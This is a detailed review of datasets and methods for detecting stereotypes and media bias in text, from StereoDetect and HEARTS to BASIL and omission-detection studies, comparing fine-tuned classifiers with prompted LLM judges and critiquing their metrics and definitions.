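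*HEARTS* (King, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expanded the dataset to 57,201 sentences by adding material on nationality and LGBTQ+ people, and named the result EMGSD. It also trained a simpler classifier on EMGSD that gives a yes-or-no answer. The classifier uses ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses one set of weights in all its layers and so has only about 12 million parameters, compared with DistilBERT's 66 million. It reached a macro-F1 (the average of each label's F1) of 81.5%, as good as the full BERT. The large language models tested in *HEARTS* reached at most 68%.

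That gap doesn't prove that the small model understands stereotypes better, because both models are scored against the dataset's own use of the word "stereotype". The fine-tuned classifier was trained on tens of thousands of examples of that use, while a prompted LLM has to rely on the ordinary meaning, which puts it at a disadvantage where the two differ.

### A stricter definition

In *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025) argue that MGSD and EMGSD confuse stereotypes with stereotypical bias, which is the use of a stereotype to judge a particular person. They define a stereotype as an overgeneralisation about a social group that most of a society endorses, and represent it in four parts (T, R, A, C): the target group, a relation, an attribute and the community that holds the belief. In "Muslims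 are violent", the target is Muslims, the relation is "are", the attribute is "violent" and the community is the United States, because they use US beliefs as the standard for their dataset. They include the relation because changing "love" to "hate" can reverse a claim even when the group and attribute stay the same.

Their dataset, StereoDetect, has 9,112 sentences, which fall into four broad classes:

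- A stereotype is a generalisation that society endorses, such as "Software developers are nerdy."
- An anti-stereotype is a generalisation that society doesn't expect, such as "Football players are weak."
- A neutral sentence may mention a group but does not generalise about it. It can even be false, like the claim that Crimean Tatars come from Central Africa.
- "Other", which the dataset itself labels "bias", covers opinionated remarks about an individual or about unnamed people, such as a sentence about a psychologist who shows no emotion.

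The stereotypes and anti-stereotypes come mostly from StereoSet, which Shejole and Bhattacharyya edited substantially. They removed items about places, such as one that calls Afghanistan war-torn, and items that made no sense, including one that places a country called "Brahmin" in the Middle East. They rewrote others so that each sentence names its group and makes a general claim. "They love to dance" became "Hispanics love to dance", and the fill-in-the-blank item about the Muslim man became "Muslims are crazy". The edits are inconsistent, since one of their examples of a corrected stereotype, "The Japanese worker was quite smart", is still about one worker.

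*Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya, 2025), by a second group at the same institute, describes a different repair of the same material. Three people relabelled each of 5,012 sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, once for stereotype and once for bias. They agreed less on bias (kappa 0.62) than on stereotype (0.77). A large RoBERTa model also did worse on bias, with a macro-F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.90 for stereotypes. Training it on both tasks together raised the bias score to 0.77.

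Some of the new labels show how much the conventions differ. The annotators decided that "My friend is Ghanaian. He is good at sports." is neither biased nor a stereotype. It would be "other" under StereoDetect's rules, because it is about an individual, but could be a stereotype under Cignarella and colleagues' definition. The annotators also decided that a remark about Bengal tigers being violent towards people is both biased and a stereotype. Under StereoDetect's rules it can't be a stereotype, because tigers aren't a social group. Two auditors could therefore run well-validated classifiers on the same text and count different things as stereotypes.

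### Neutral sentences that the classifiers flag

MGSD's sources contain few plain facts about groups. StereoSet's "unrelated" options are deliberately irrelevant, so they don't represent the many sensible sentences in real articles that mention Muslims or nurses without generalising about any group. Shejole and Bhattacharyya added sentences of this kind from Wikipedia, along with false versions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then tested the two earlier classifiers on a few simple sentences.

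| Sentence | Trained on MGSD | Trained on EMGSD | Label they consider correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello, my dog is cute. | Gender stereotype | Not a stereotype | Neutral |
| Humans eat food. | Gender stereotype | Stereotype | Neutral |
| Man went to the mosque. | Gender stereotype | Stereotype | Neutral |
| Not all Muslims are violent. | Religious stereotype | Stereotype | Neutral |
| Asians are good at math. | Racial anti-stereotype | Stereotype | Stereotype |

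StereoDetect's own model also got the mosque sentence wrong, labelling it "other". These examples are hand-picked failures, so they don't show how often such errors happen. On the full test set of 1,850 sentences, the EMGSD classifier had an F1 of 0.495 for stereotypes and a macro-F1 of 0.629. Since 376 of the sentences are stereotypes, those two scores imply that it caught 293 of them and wrongly flagged 514 of the other 1,474. Its sensitivity was therefore about 0.78 and its specificity about 0.65. Youden's J was 0.43, so a 10-point gap between two groups would show up as about 4 points.

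Some of those 514 false flags come from different definitions of a stereotype. The test includes 372 sentences from the "other" class, many of them StereoSet items about individuals. If a classifier trained on StereoSet's labels flagged the stereotypical ones, it would be correct under those labels. But even if it flagged all 372, at least 142 of the false flags would be on neutral or anti-stereotypical sentences. The MGSD classifier did worse, with a macro-F1 of 0.44.

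### StereoDetect's own scores

The best model trained on StereoDetect was Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with a macro-F1 of 0.946 and an F1 of 0.904 on stereotypes alone. RoBERTa-large, with about 355 million parameters, had a macro-F1 of 0.912 and scored 0.806 on stereotypes. Without fine-tuning, the three LLMs tested scored at most 0.57 on stereotypes, and they often mistook anti-stereotypes for stereotypes or neutral remarks. As printed, the prompt without examples defines a stereotype as a belief "prevalent in science", presumably a slip for "society". The error probably had little effect on the results, because Llama and Gemma scored about the same with the other prompts, which use "society".

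The fine-tuned Gemma model's scores on sentences about sexual orientation look too good: a perfect 1.000 on every measure. The stereotypes came from an existing collection of anti-LGBTQ+ statements, and the anti-stereotypes from GPT-4o, which was instructed to be uplifting. The neutral sentences came from Wikipedia and GPT-4o's altered copies of it. A model could sort these sentences by tone and style without detecting whether they made generalisations. Shejole and Bhattacharyya suggest that the simple split between negative stereotypes and affirming anti-stereotypes explains the result. They also kept only the neutral sentences that all three annotators accepted, which leaves out borderline cases that an auditor would meet in real text.

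A classifier for stereotypes in this sense can't rely on the sentence alone, because whether a generalisation is a stereotype depends on what a society believes. Shejole and Bhattacharyya therefore recommend that a detector give no answer about groups missing from its training data. Yet they count their model's correct labelling of "Asians are good at math" as a success, although Asians were not among its training groups. Gemma had probably already learned that stereotype from web text during pretraining. A small encoder would have learned fewer stereotypes, and neither would reliably recognise those of a society that writes little in English.

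### What HEARTS offers in defence

King and colleagues give two kinds of evidence for their approach. One is agreement between annotators, with a kappa of 0.82, far above the 0.21 of MBIC's crowdworkers, so their labels are plainly not arbitrary. But agreement on sentences written to express a stereotype doesn't show that the classifier can correctly label kinds of sentence the dataset lacks, such as "Man went to the mosque".

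King and colleagues also check which words the classifier relies on. They use SHAP and LIME, two methods for estimating how much each word contributed to a prediction, and combine them into a confidence measure for the explanation. When the classifier is right, it tends to give the most weight to the words that carry the stereotype, and the confidence measure tends to be higher. But the measure's correlation with correct predictions is only 0.18, too weak for an auditor to use it to filter out false flags.

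Explanations that highlight influential words also don't help a reader notice the most worrying error, which is flagging a sentence that denies a stereotype. If a classifier relies on "Muslims" and "violent" to flag "Muslims are violent", the explanation looks sensible. The explanation could highlight the same two words if the classifier flagged "Not all Muslims are violent", and a reader who saw only the highlighting would find it just as sensible.

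King and colleagues used their classifier to audit 16 LLMs, giving each one 1,050 neutral prompts. Stereotype rates fell by 23% from one generation of models to the next, and were highest for Meta's Llama family and lowest for Anthropic's Claude. The ranking may well be right, but the classifier could flag a model more often because it frequently names groups or answers prompts by warning against stereotypes. Anyone relying on the ranking would want to see a sample of the flagged answers.

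### When naming a group raises the score

If nearly every sentence about Muslims in the training data is a stereotype or its opposite, a classifier can do well by treating the word "Muslims" as a warning sign. Pairs like those in CrowS-Pairs could teach this more directly. If a developer labels "Women can't drive" a stereotype and "Men can't drive" not one, only the group's name separates the two examples. Researchers call this a shortcut, a cue that works on the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. An ordinary test won't reveal it, because the test sentences come from the same source and the shortcut works on them too. Shortcuts based on group names can't explain the MGSD classifier's mistake on "Hello, my dog is cute", which names no group. That error probably reflects a general lack of everyday sentences in the training data.

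*Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) found the same weakness in five hate-speech detectors. The researchers filled each of 333 sentence templates, such as "I hate [group]", with seven groups in turn, making 2,331 sentences. Only the group changes within a template, so the score should stay the same. All five detectors gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, black people and Muslims, and lower scores to those about women and disabled people. The largest shift, about 34 percentage points upwards for black people, came from ToxDect-roberta, which its developers had trained specifically to reduce such bias.

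Shifts like these make error rates differ between groups. On more natural posts written by an LLM, ToxDect-roberta caught 97% of the hateful posts about Muslims but only 25% of those about women. The posts about women may have been subtler, so the names may not explain the whole difference, but an audit using this detector would still have missed most of the hateful posts about women.

Jin and colleagues also found that the detectors mistook negative emotion for hatred. On 523 harmless posts that expressed feelings such as anger or sadness, many of them objecting to hate speech, an older detector, HateBERT, was right only 32% of the time, compared with 83% for Google's Perspective API and 94% for the larger, eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3. By 2024 the problem had shrunk a lot in the larger models, but it was still severe in the small classifiers that make cheap audits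 possible.

### Stating, reporting and rejecting a stereotype

Consider three sentences that an audit of news about Muslims might turn up.

| Sentence | Use of the stereotype | Class under StereoDetect's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims are violent. | States it | Stereotype |
| One in three people surveyed agreed that Muslims are violent. | Reports it | Probably neutral |
| Not all Muslims are violent. | Rejects it | Neutral |

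All three sentences contain "Muslims are violent" or something very close. The MGSD and EMGSD classifiers both flagged the last one despite its "not all", so they are unlikely to do better with "people surveyed agreed that".

Suppose two outlets each publish 1,000 sentences about Muslims. The first states the stereotype 20 times, reports it 10 times and rejects it 10 times. The second states it 5 times, reports it 40 times and rejects it 40 times, because it covers prejudice as a subject. A classifier that flags all of these sentences gives the first outlet a rate of 4% and the second 8.5%, so the second looks more prejudiced because it writes more about prejudice. Counting only the sentences that state the stereotype gives 2% and 0.5%.

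Quoting or denying a stereotype can still do harm. A newspaper can spread a stereotype by quoting it every week, and "Not all Muslims are violent" is a grudging defence that many Muslims would not welcome. It would be better to count statements, quotations and denials separately, but none of the datasets above has labels for this. An LLM judge can be given the distinction in written instructions, as in Fan and colleagues' rule about sentences that repeat a stereotype in order to reject it, whereas a classifier has to learn it from labelled examples of each use.

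### Marking the words

Another approach is to label the biased words instead of the whole sentence. *Responsible AI in NLP*, by Powers, Dbias's lead author Shaina Raza, and colleagues (2025), presents GUS-Net, which was built to mark generalisations, unfair language and stereotypes. In "All teenagers are lazy", it should mark "teenagers" as a generalisation and "lazy" as unfair. The marks can overlap, so a word may be part of both a generalisation and a longer stereotype. Because the marks show where the flagged words are, an auditor can see in a few seconds whether they are inside a quotation or after a "not".

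An LLM wrote the training data, which consists of 3,739 short statements and questions about groups. GPT-4o proposed the labels, and people corrected them. Krippendorff's alpha between the human annotators was 0.78. The best model was a standard BERT, with a macro-F1 of 0.80, but that average includes neutral words, which are easy to recognise. BERT's F1 was 0.90 for stereotypes, 0.74 for generalisations and 0.61 for unfair language, where DistilBERT scored 0.14. LLMs had trouble with the output format. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, returned the right number of labels for 58% of the test sentences, and its macro-F1 on those was 0.31.

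GUS-Net doesn't remove the shortcut, and its labels may even strengthen it. Powers and colleagues asked for statements with a positive or negative bias towards a group and discarded any that didn't mention one. In "Women are gossips", they mark "Women" as a generalisation. A model trained on many such sentences could easily learn to mark the names of groups wherever they occur. The written definition of a stereotype also covers any statement that "contains" one, which seems to include a report or a denial. On BABE's news sentences, the share of words that GUS-Net marked correlated at 0.42 with the share that the experts marked, so it partly agrees with the experts outside its own data, but not precisely enough to replace them.

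The European Union's AI Act requires companies that train LLMs to look for bias in their training data. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) describe a pipeline for doing this in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*. It finds sentences that mention a group, detects and filters out explicit stereotypes, and separately measures how often each group appears. The researchers gave an LLM only narrow subtasks that rest on sociolinguistic research or that people can easily check, and they evaluated each component separately before testing its effect on models. The components reduced both explicit stereotypes and uneven representation of groups in the text. But LLMs of up to eight billion parameters that were fine-tuned on the cleaned text did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks.

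## Slanted articles made of neutral sentences: the BASIL corpus

BABE's annotators judged each sentence by itself, so their labels leave out slant that only appears to someone who knows the rest of the article. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) introduced BASIL (Bias Annotation Spans on the Informational Level), a corpus built to study that kind of slant. *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024) counted only two datasets, including BASIL, whose annotators labelled sentences for media bias with the article in view.

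### One event, three outlets

BASIL contains 300 articles in 100 sets of three, with ten sets for each year from 2010 to 2019. Each set covers one event, with one article each from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Annotators read the three articles together without knowing which outlet had published each one. They marked every stretch of text likely to change a reader's feelings about one of the story's main people or groups, recorded which person or group it concerned and whether the effect was positive or negative, and labelled it as lexical or informational.

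Lexical bias comes from an article's wording. In one Fox News story, the Republican Paul Ryan "stood his ground against a barrage of Biden grins, guffaws, snickers and interruptions". An editor could replace the loaded words and keep the facts.

Informational bias comes from the choice of facts. Fan and colleagues define it as tangential, speculative or background information that sways readers' opinions of someone in the news. Their example is a Fox News report that Democratic presidential candidates were demanding the release of the Mueller report, on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The article added that several candidates had used the occasion to gather new supporters and their email addresses. This detail would be ordinary in a story about campaign methods, but here it implies that the candidates were exploiting the issue.

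Van den Berg and Markert (2020), in *Context in Informational Bias Detection*, give the example of a sentence describing Mike Huckabee as Arkansas's longest-serving governor, from the Huffington Post's report that he was running for president. BASIL's annotators labelled this neutral-sounding sentence as informational bias because it works as praise in an article announcing a candidacy. In an article about ageing Republicans losing touch with younger voters, the same sentence could count against him.

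Of the 1,727 marked spans, 1,249 (72%) were informational bias and 478 were lexical bias. Lexical bias was concentrated in the first quarter of articles, where writers try to hook the reader, while informational bias appeared throughout. Almost half of the informational bias was inside quotations, which let journalists pass on someone else's opinion while staying neutral in their own voice.

Counting sentences instead of spans gives a similar result. About 20% of BASIL's sentences (1,623 of 7,977) contain one type of bias or the other, but only 448 contain lexical bias. A perfect detector of loaded wording would therefore miss 72% of the biased sentences.

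However, BASIL's annotators could only mark text that was in an article. The corpus therefore covers slanted inclusion but doesn't directly record facts that an article left out.

### What the annotators disagreed about

Two people marked each triplet separately, then discussed their differences and settled on final labels. Before the discussion, their spans overlapped with an F1 of 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for the rarer lexical bias. Each person's original spans matched the final labels much better, at 0.70 and 0.56, as expected since the same two people chose those labels. They disagreed mainly about whether a passage was biased. Where both had marked the same text, they nearly always agreed on whom the bias affected (kappa 0.92) and in which direction (0.84).

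Some disagreements came from the annotators' own politics. For example, a liberal annotator might mark a politician's support for an anti-abortion law as a negative detail when the article was only reporting a position. Other disagreements were about whether a detail was relevant background or a gratuitous aside. The annotators settled those by checking the other two articles in the triplet. If another outlet had included the same detail, it was probably relevant.

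That procedure is sensible, but it makes some of BASIL's labels depend on evidence outside the article. A person or model given only one of the three articles might not reproduce those labels.

### Adding context to small classifiers, 2019 to 2022

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on single sentences and got an F1 of 0.433 for informational bias and 0.315 for lexical bias (loaded wording). F1 tends to be lower for rarer categories, so the lower lexical score doesn't necessarily mean that loaded wording is harder to detect. Flagging every sentence would score about 0.27 for informational bias and 0.11 for lexical bias, and BERT improved on that baseline more for lexical bias.

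The scores were also somewhat inflated because the sentences were split at random between the training and test sets, so BERT could train on one sentence from an article and be tested on a neighbouring one. When van den Berg and Markert kept all the coverage of an event on the same side of the split, RoBERTa's F1 for informational bias fell from 0.499 to 0.422. The lower figure is the relevant one for an auditor whose articles are about new events.

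They then gave the classifier three kinds of context. To include neighbouring sentences, they fed RoBERTa five or ten sentences at a time and had it label each one. To include the whole article, they used a second network to process its encoded sentences in order, and the classifier combined the result with the sentence being classified. To include other coverage of the same event, they did the same with all three articles in the triplet.

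Guo and Zhu (2022), in *Modeling Multi-level Context for Informational Bias Detection*, combined all three kinds of context in a model called MultiCTX. They first trained the sentence encoder to place a sentence near one with the same label from another outlet's report of the same event, and away from one with the opposite label in its own article, so that an outlet's house style would be of little use. They then linked related sentences, such as those that mention the same person, and let the classifier use these links when labelling a sentence.

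The table gives the results for informational bias, with Youden's J worked out from precision, recall and the number of biased sentences.

| What the classifier could use | Precision | Recall | F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone (RoBERTa) | 0.431 | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.31 |
| Neighbouring sentences, in fives | 0.423 | 0.369 | 0.387 | 0.28 |
| Whole article | 0.388 | 0.478 | 0.428 | 0.34 |
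| Three articles on the event | 0.397 | 0.496 | 0.441 | 0.36 |
| All three kinds (MultiCTX) | 0.478 | 0.445 | 0.461 | 0.36 |

Van den Berg and Markert found a statistically significant improvement only with event context. Neighbouring sentences made the results worse, which they blame on a shortage of data. Grouping the sentences in fives left about 1,650 training examples instead of 6,400, so the result probably doesn't mean that neighbouring sentences are useless.

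MultiCTX's results support that explanation. Its encoder scored 0.435 with no links between sentences, 0.455 with links only between nearby sentences, and 0.458 with only the links that can reach across the event's coverage. Guo and Zhu conclude that event context matters more than neighbouring sentences, but the 0.003 difference is smaller than the variation between their training runs. They also re-ran the earlier event model with shorter training and got 0.429, barely better than their 0.421 for RoBERTa alone.

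One of Guo and Zhu's examples shows why neighbouring sentences should help. "Mr. Mattis, a retired four-star Marine general, was rebuffed" seems a bare statement until the reader learns from the previous sentence that Mattis, the defence secretary, had gone to the White House to change the president's mind about Syria. Guo and Zhu read the mention of his rank as a dig at Mattis. It could equally be a dig at the president for ignoring a general, so the context shows that the detail adds slant, but not against whom.

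*HierBias* presents a theorem that using the whole document lowers the error of the best possible classifier, as long as the document's sentences carry information about each other. The BASIL classifiers were far from the best possible, with only 1,221 sentences of informational bias to learn from, and context raised their F1 by at most four points.

Event context helped most where the wording itself showed the least bias. Without that context, RoBERTa detected 55% of the biased sentences inside quotations but only 28% of those outside them. Adding it raised detection outside quotations to 39%.

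This dependence on quotations could distort a comparison of outlets. Fox News and the New York Times had almost the same share of sentences with informational bias, at 15.7% and 14.9%. But 52% of the bias spans at Fox were in quotations, compared with 32% at the Times. A classifier that reacts to quotation would probably catch more of the bias at Fox, so an auditor could report a difference that BASIL's annotators hadn't found.

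A larger model did not clearly do better. Menzner and Leidner fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on BASIL and reported an F1 of 0.640, but about 45% of their test sentences were biased, so flagging every sentence would have scored 0.62. The model's J was 0.32, about the same as RoBERTa's.

### Language models that read whole articles

Current LLMs can easily process all three articles of a triplet at once, so the technical obstacle these researchers worked on no longer exists. The newest tests of whole-article reading use labels other than BASIL's and measure related but different abilities.

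The main results for MABPD, a system of debating LLM agents from Joshi and colleagues (September 2026), are on single sentences from BABE, but the paper also tests it on 644 whole news articles that people had labelled as hyperpartisan or not. The agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, classified 75.0% of the articles correctly without any training on them, compared with 82.2% for the best of the trained systems. They caught 88.8% of the hyperpartisan articles, but only 61.4% of the articles they flagged were hyperpartisan. These figures imply a specificity of about 0.67, so the agents flagged about a third of the articles that were not hyperpartisan.

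The agents read at most the first 600 words of each article, which cut 206 articles short. This doesn't seem to have lowered accuracy, which was higher on the shortened articles (80.6%) than on the rest (72.4%). Hyperpartisan articles also tend to be openly opinionated, which is a bigger limitation. Joshi and colleagues suspect that the system overreacts to that style, and success on such articles is weak evidence that it can detect slant in neutral sentences.

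MABPD's debate rules make omission especially hard for it to detect. An agent's vote for "biased" counts only if it quotes supporting text, which the system checks against the article. This guards well against invented evidence, but an agent can't quote a fact that the article leaves out. The researchers sorted 100 of the biased BABE sentences that the system had missed, and attributed 46 to omission and 32 to the selection of sources.

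*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, October 2026) tests whether LLMs can find the passages responsible for an article's slant. Two trained annotators read 50 English news articles, averaging about 750 words, on subjects such as Covid-19, migration and the war in Ukraine. They looked for nine "cognitive bias triggers", ways of writing that exploit a reader's mental shortcuts. One is authority bias, where an expert's credentials take the place of evidence. Another is illusory truth, where repetition makes a claim seem better supported than it is. A third person settled the final labels.

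A judge needs the whole article to identify many of these triggers. For example, an expert's assertion counts as authority bias only if the article gives no evidence for it. The scheme doesn't cover omission as such, because every trigger had to be something an annotator could mark.

Six leading LLMs did the same two tasks, identifying which triggers an article contained and copying out the passages. Three came from US companies (OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.5), and the others were Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 and Mistral Medium 3.5.

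| | Which triggers are present (F1) | Where they are (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Six LLMs, instructions only | 0.45–0.62 | 0.06–0.15 |
| Six LLMs, with ten worked examples | 0.64–0.69 | 0.17–0.22 |
| One annotator against the other | 0.745 | 0.50 |

The models appear close to human on the first task, but the nine triggers differ greatly in frequency, and illusory truth occurs in 45 of the 50 articles. Naming the four most common triggers for every article would score 0.59, so some of the gain from the worked examples may come from learning which triggers are common. The models named exactly the right set of triggers for at most 13% of the articles, while the two annotators agreed on the full set for 36%.

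The models' mistakes on the second task suggest that they were reacting to surface features. In one article with no triggers, all six models found authority bias in a sentence that merely cited a health agency for a fact, and negativity bias in a bare statement of how many people had died. More than half of the passages they marked for authority bias were in articles without that trigger. Of the passages they marked for authority bias that no annotator had marked for anything, 59% contained a word such as "expert" or "study", compared with 26% of random passages of the same length. The prompt included the rest of the article, but the models evidently didn't always use it to check whether the expert had evidence.

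The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which got one-line definitions while the annotators had a full codebook and two rounds of practice. Fettach and De Bie also didn't ask for extended reasoning. Still, to check an LLM's verdict, an auditor needs to see the passages it is based on, and these models often identified the wrong ones.

Human readers are also an unreliable standard here. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans and four LLMs rate whole news articles for four kinds of bias. People given the same definition agreed fairly well about political bias (alpha = 0.56) but much less about context bias, which includes omission and one-sided sourcing (alpha = 0.18). These readers were untrained, so careful annotators might agree more, but the result doesn't support the idea that slant becomes obvious once people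 have the full text.

The LLMs' ratings also depended more than people's did on how context bias was defined. Switching between three definitions moved the average human rating by up to 0.21 points on a six-point scale, and the LLMs' averages by up to 0.71 to 0.78. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed well with each other (correlations of 0.73 to 0.82), but correlations between LLMs and people were only 0.26 to 0.51. Noise in individual people's ratings may explain some of that difference. Even so, checking one LLM against another does little to show whether its ratings match readers'.

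### Facts that are missing from the whole article

The argument for longer input is that this kind of slant lies in the relation between sentences, so a judge that sees them all can find it. This is partly right. In a ten-sentence article about a mayor accused of steering contracts to a cousin, nine sentences might accurately describe the accusation and the last might say that the city's auditors found no wrongdoing. A sentence classifier would have nothing to flag, but an LLM judge that reads the whole article can detect the nine-to-one imbalance and that the auditors' finding comes last.

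Deleting the last sentence makes the article more misleading, but it also leaves the judge without two sides to compare. A judge that checks for imbalance within the text might rate the shortened version as less biased. Providing more of the same article won't help unless the judge already has information about the auditors. Article-level ratings of encyclopedias have the same limitation.

Researchers studying omission have mostly used outside sources. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) argues that finding an underplayed or excluded fact requires other accounts of the event. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a misinformation detector built on this idea. The detector retrieves articles on the same subject from about the same time, has an LLM state which fact the article being checked lacks by comparison, and gives that statement to a classifier along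 with the article. *RCMN* (2026) found that models given only a claim and its immediate context could often tell how readers would probably interpret a message, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when it did so by omission.

LLM judges can miss omissions even when they are given the outside source, according to experiments on medical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges a consultation transcript and a note summarising it. Some notes had a fact removed, and others had something added or altered. The researchers compared each judge's score for a flawed note with its score for the correct version. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note scored lower 79% to 94% of the time when it had an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Ties counted as half,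 so guessing would give 50%.

In practice, a judge sees one note and has no perfect version to compare it with. The best numerical-scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its flags were close to useless for finding omissions. Telling the judge to check for completeness, or asking it eight times, mostly changed how often it flagged notes and didn't make the flags much more informative.

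An earlier benchmark, *AbsenceBench* (2025), had found the same weakness in a simpler setting. Models did poorly at identifying information missing from a document, but did much better when the researchers put a placeholder where each missing piece had been. The researchers attribute this to attention, the mechanism by which an LLM relates one part of its input to another, because missing text leaves nothing in the input to attend to. An auditor can't insert placeholders without already knowing what is missing.

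Breaking the task into steps worked better. Fox and colleagues first had a model list the facts in the transcript, then asked it separately whether each one was in the note. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to go through the same steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions, but a flag was now evidence of an omission, and in the version with separate questions, each flag identified the missing fact.

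These results call for some caution when applied to news. The researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and they ran the eight original judges without extended reasoning. With a judge from Google's Gemini family, one design did detect about a fifth of the omissions on single notes with few false alarms, although omissions remained harder to detect than additions. The general method could still be adapted to news fairly easily, since an auditor could list the facts in several outlets' reports of an event and check each one against the article in question.

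News has no equivalent of the transcript, so the auditor also has to decide which facts an article should contain. *Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (2023) counts an article as omitting information if it lacks content that other articles include about the people or groups with a stake in the story. Shorter articles will tend to look more biased under this rule. In BASIL, Huffington Post articles average 23 sentences and New York Times articles about 30, so the Huffington Post would be at a disadvantage regardless of its politics.

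Weighting facts by importance would reduce the problem, but importance is a matter of judgment. When Fox and colleagues had two leading LLMs grade the same medical details without a rubric, the models agreed with a kappa of only 0.18. With a written rubric, a different pair of models grading a different set of details reached 0.66, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. A similar rubric for news would have to specify which facts matter to a political story, and people of different politics would probably write it differently.

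Omission is also part of ordinary journalism. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts the omissions in 1,000 English and Chinese news articles into eight types, such as leaving out comparative data, other viewpoints or who was responsible. One type, simplifying complex issues, was more common in real news than in fake news.

What a comparison reveals also depends on which articles are compared. If every outlet leaves out the auditors' finding about the mayor, comparing their articles won't reveal the omission. If only one outlet has discovered the finding, the rule BASIL's annotators used to settle disputes would not support treating it as relevant background, although it may be the most important fact in the story.

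## Fine-tuned classifiers against prompted LLMs on twelve datasets

HEARTS and StereoDetect each compared trained classifiers with prompted LLMs on a single dataset, whose labels the classifiers had learned from. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, ran the comparison on twelve datasets. Their fine-tuned models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, beat prompted LLMs with up to 72 billion. The result is sound for these datasets but easy to misread, because about three quarters of the test texts are biased and the classifiers had trained on the same twelve sources.

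### Twelve sources, one set of labels

The benchmark contains 46,781 English texts, mostly single sentences, online posts and short scenarios. StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, RedditBias, WinoQueer and BBQ (a set of questions about pairs of people) supply stereotypes. HateXplain, ImplicitHate, SBIC and ToxiGen supply hateful or toxic statements. An LLM wrote the ToxiGen statements. BEC-Pro, WinoBias and Winogender consist of sentences that link a gender to an occupation.

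The task is to classify each text by which of nine demographic axes it targets: gender, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status or physical appearance. About 12% of the biased texts target more than one. A text that targets none counts as unbiased, so the task excludes the political slant that BABE's raters looked for.

The twelve datasets categorize groups differently, and Majumdar and colleagues reconciled the categories with fixed rules instead of relabelling the texts. Bias against Arabs counts as racial, bias against transgender people as gender bias, and bias against Jews as both racial and religious. They used 53% of the texts for training and 47% for testing, then removed 3,657 test texts that were nearly identical in meaning to a training text, leaving about 18,300 test texts.

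The classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, each with nine outputs, one per axis. Some versions used a reweighted loss, which penalises mistakes on rare categories more heavily. The LLM prompts contained a written policy with examples of biased and safe text for each axis. Few-shot prompts also included five or ten worked examples, chosen as the labelled training texts most similar to the one being judged, while zero-shot prompts included none.

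### The score for flagging everything

In the table below, "missed" is the share of biased texts the model did not flag, and "false alarms" is the share of unbiased texts it flagged. Youden's J is 1 minus the sum of these two shares. "Exact match" means the model named exactly the right set of axes. The table shows the reweighted versions of the classifiers.

| Model | F1 | Missed | False alarms | J | Exact match |
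|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base (125M) | 0.920 | 5% | 33% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.930 | 3% | 33% | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | 0.938 | 5% | 23% | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5B) | 0.912 | 4% | 43% | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 0.837 | 11% | 69% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4 9B, ten examples | 0.870 | 2% | 78% | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, zero-shot | 0.834 | 15% | 53% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
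| Llama 3.1 70B, ten examples | 0.888 | 5% | 56% | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, ten examples | 0.874 | 8% | 55% | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, zero-shot | 0.689 | 44% | 18% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, ten examples | 0.752 | 36% | 19% | 0.46 | 0.49 |

A program that flagged every text would score a higher F1 than 0.83. If a share p of the texts is biased, that program has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). About 70% of the whole dataset is biased, which gives 0.82, but the share is higher in the test set. A model's F1, miss rate and false-alarm rate together determine p. The figures for RoBERTa-base, GLM-4 and Llama 70B all give about 74%, so flagging every text in the test set would score 0.85.

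None of the zero-shot LLMs reached 0.85, and the best few-shot result was less than four points above it. GLM-4 came close to flagging everything, as it flagged 98% of the biased texts and 78% of the unbiased ones. The classifiers had a much higher J than the few-shot LLMs, although their scores were only slightly higher (0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.87 to 0.89). If the error rates are the same for two groups, a true gap of 10 percentage points between them would appear as about 7 points with DeBERTa and 4 with Llama 70B.

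Bias is much rarer in most text that auditors work with. At these error rates, in a collection where 5% of texts are biased, Llama 70B would flag 58% of all texts and DeBERTa would flag 26%. About four in five of DeBERTa's flags would be wrong. Ordinary text should cause fewer false alarms, because many of the benchmark's unbiased texts are deliberately hard. One is a comment complaining that "they think every black person is a criminal", which reports a stereotype to reject it. Another is a BBQ scenario about a Mormon and an atheist in which the atheist turns out to have several wives.

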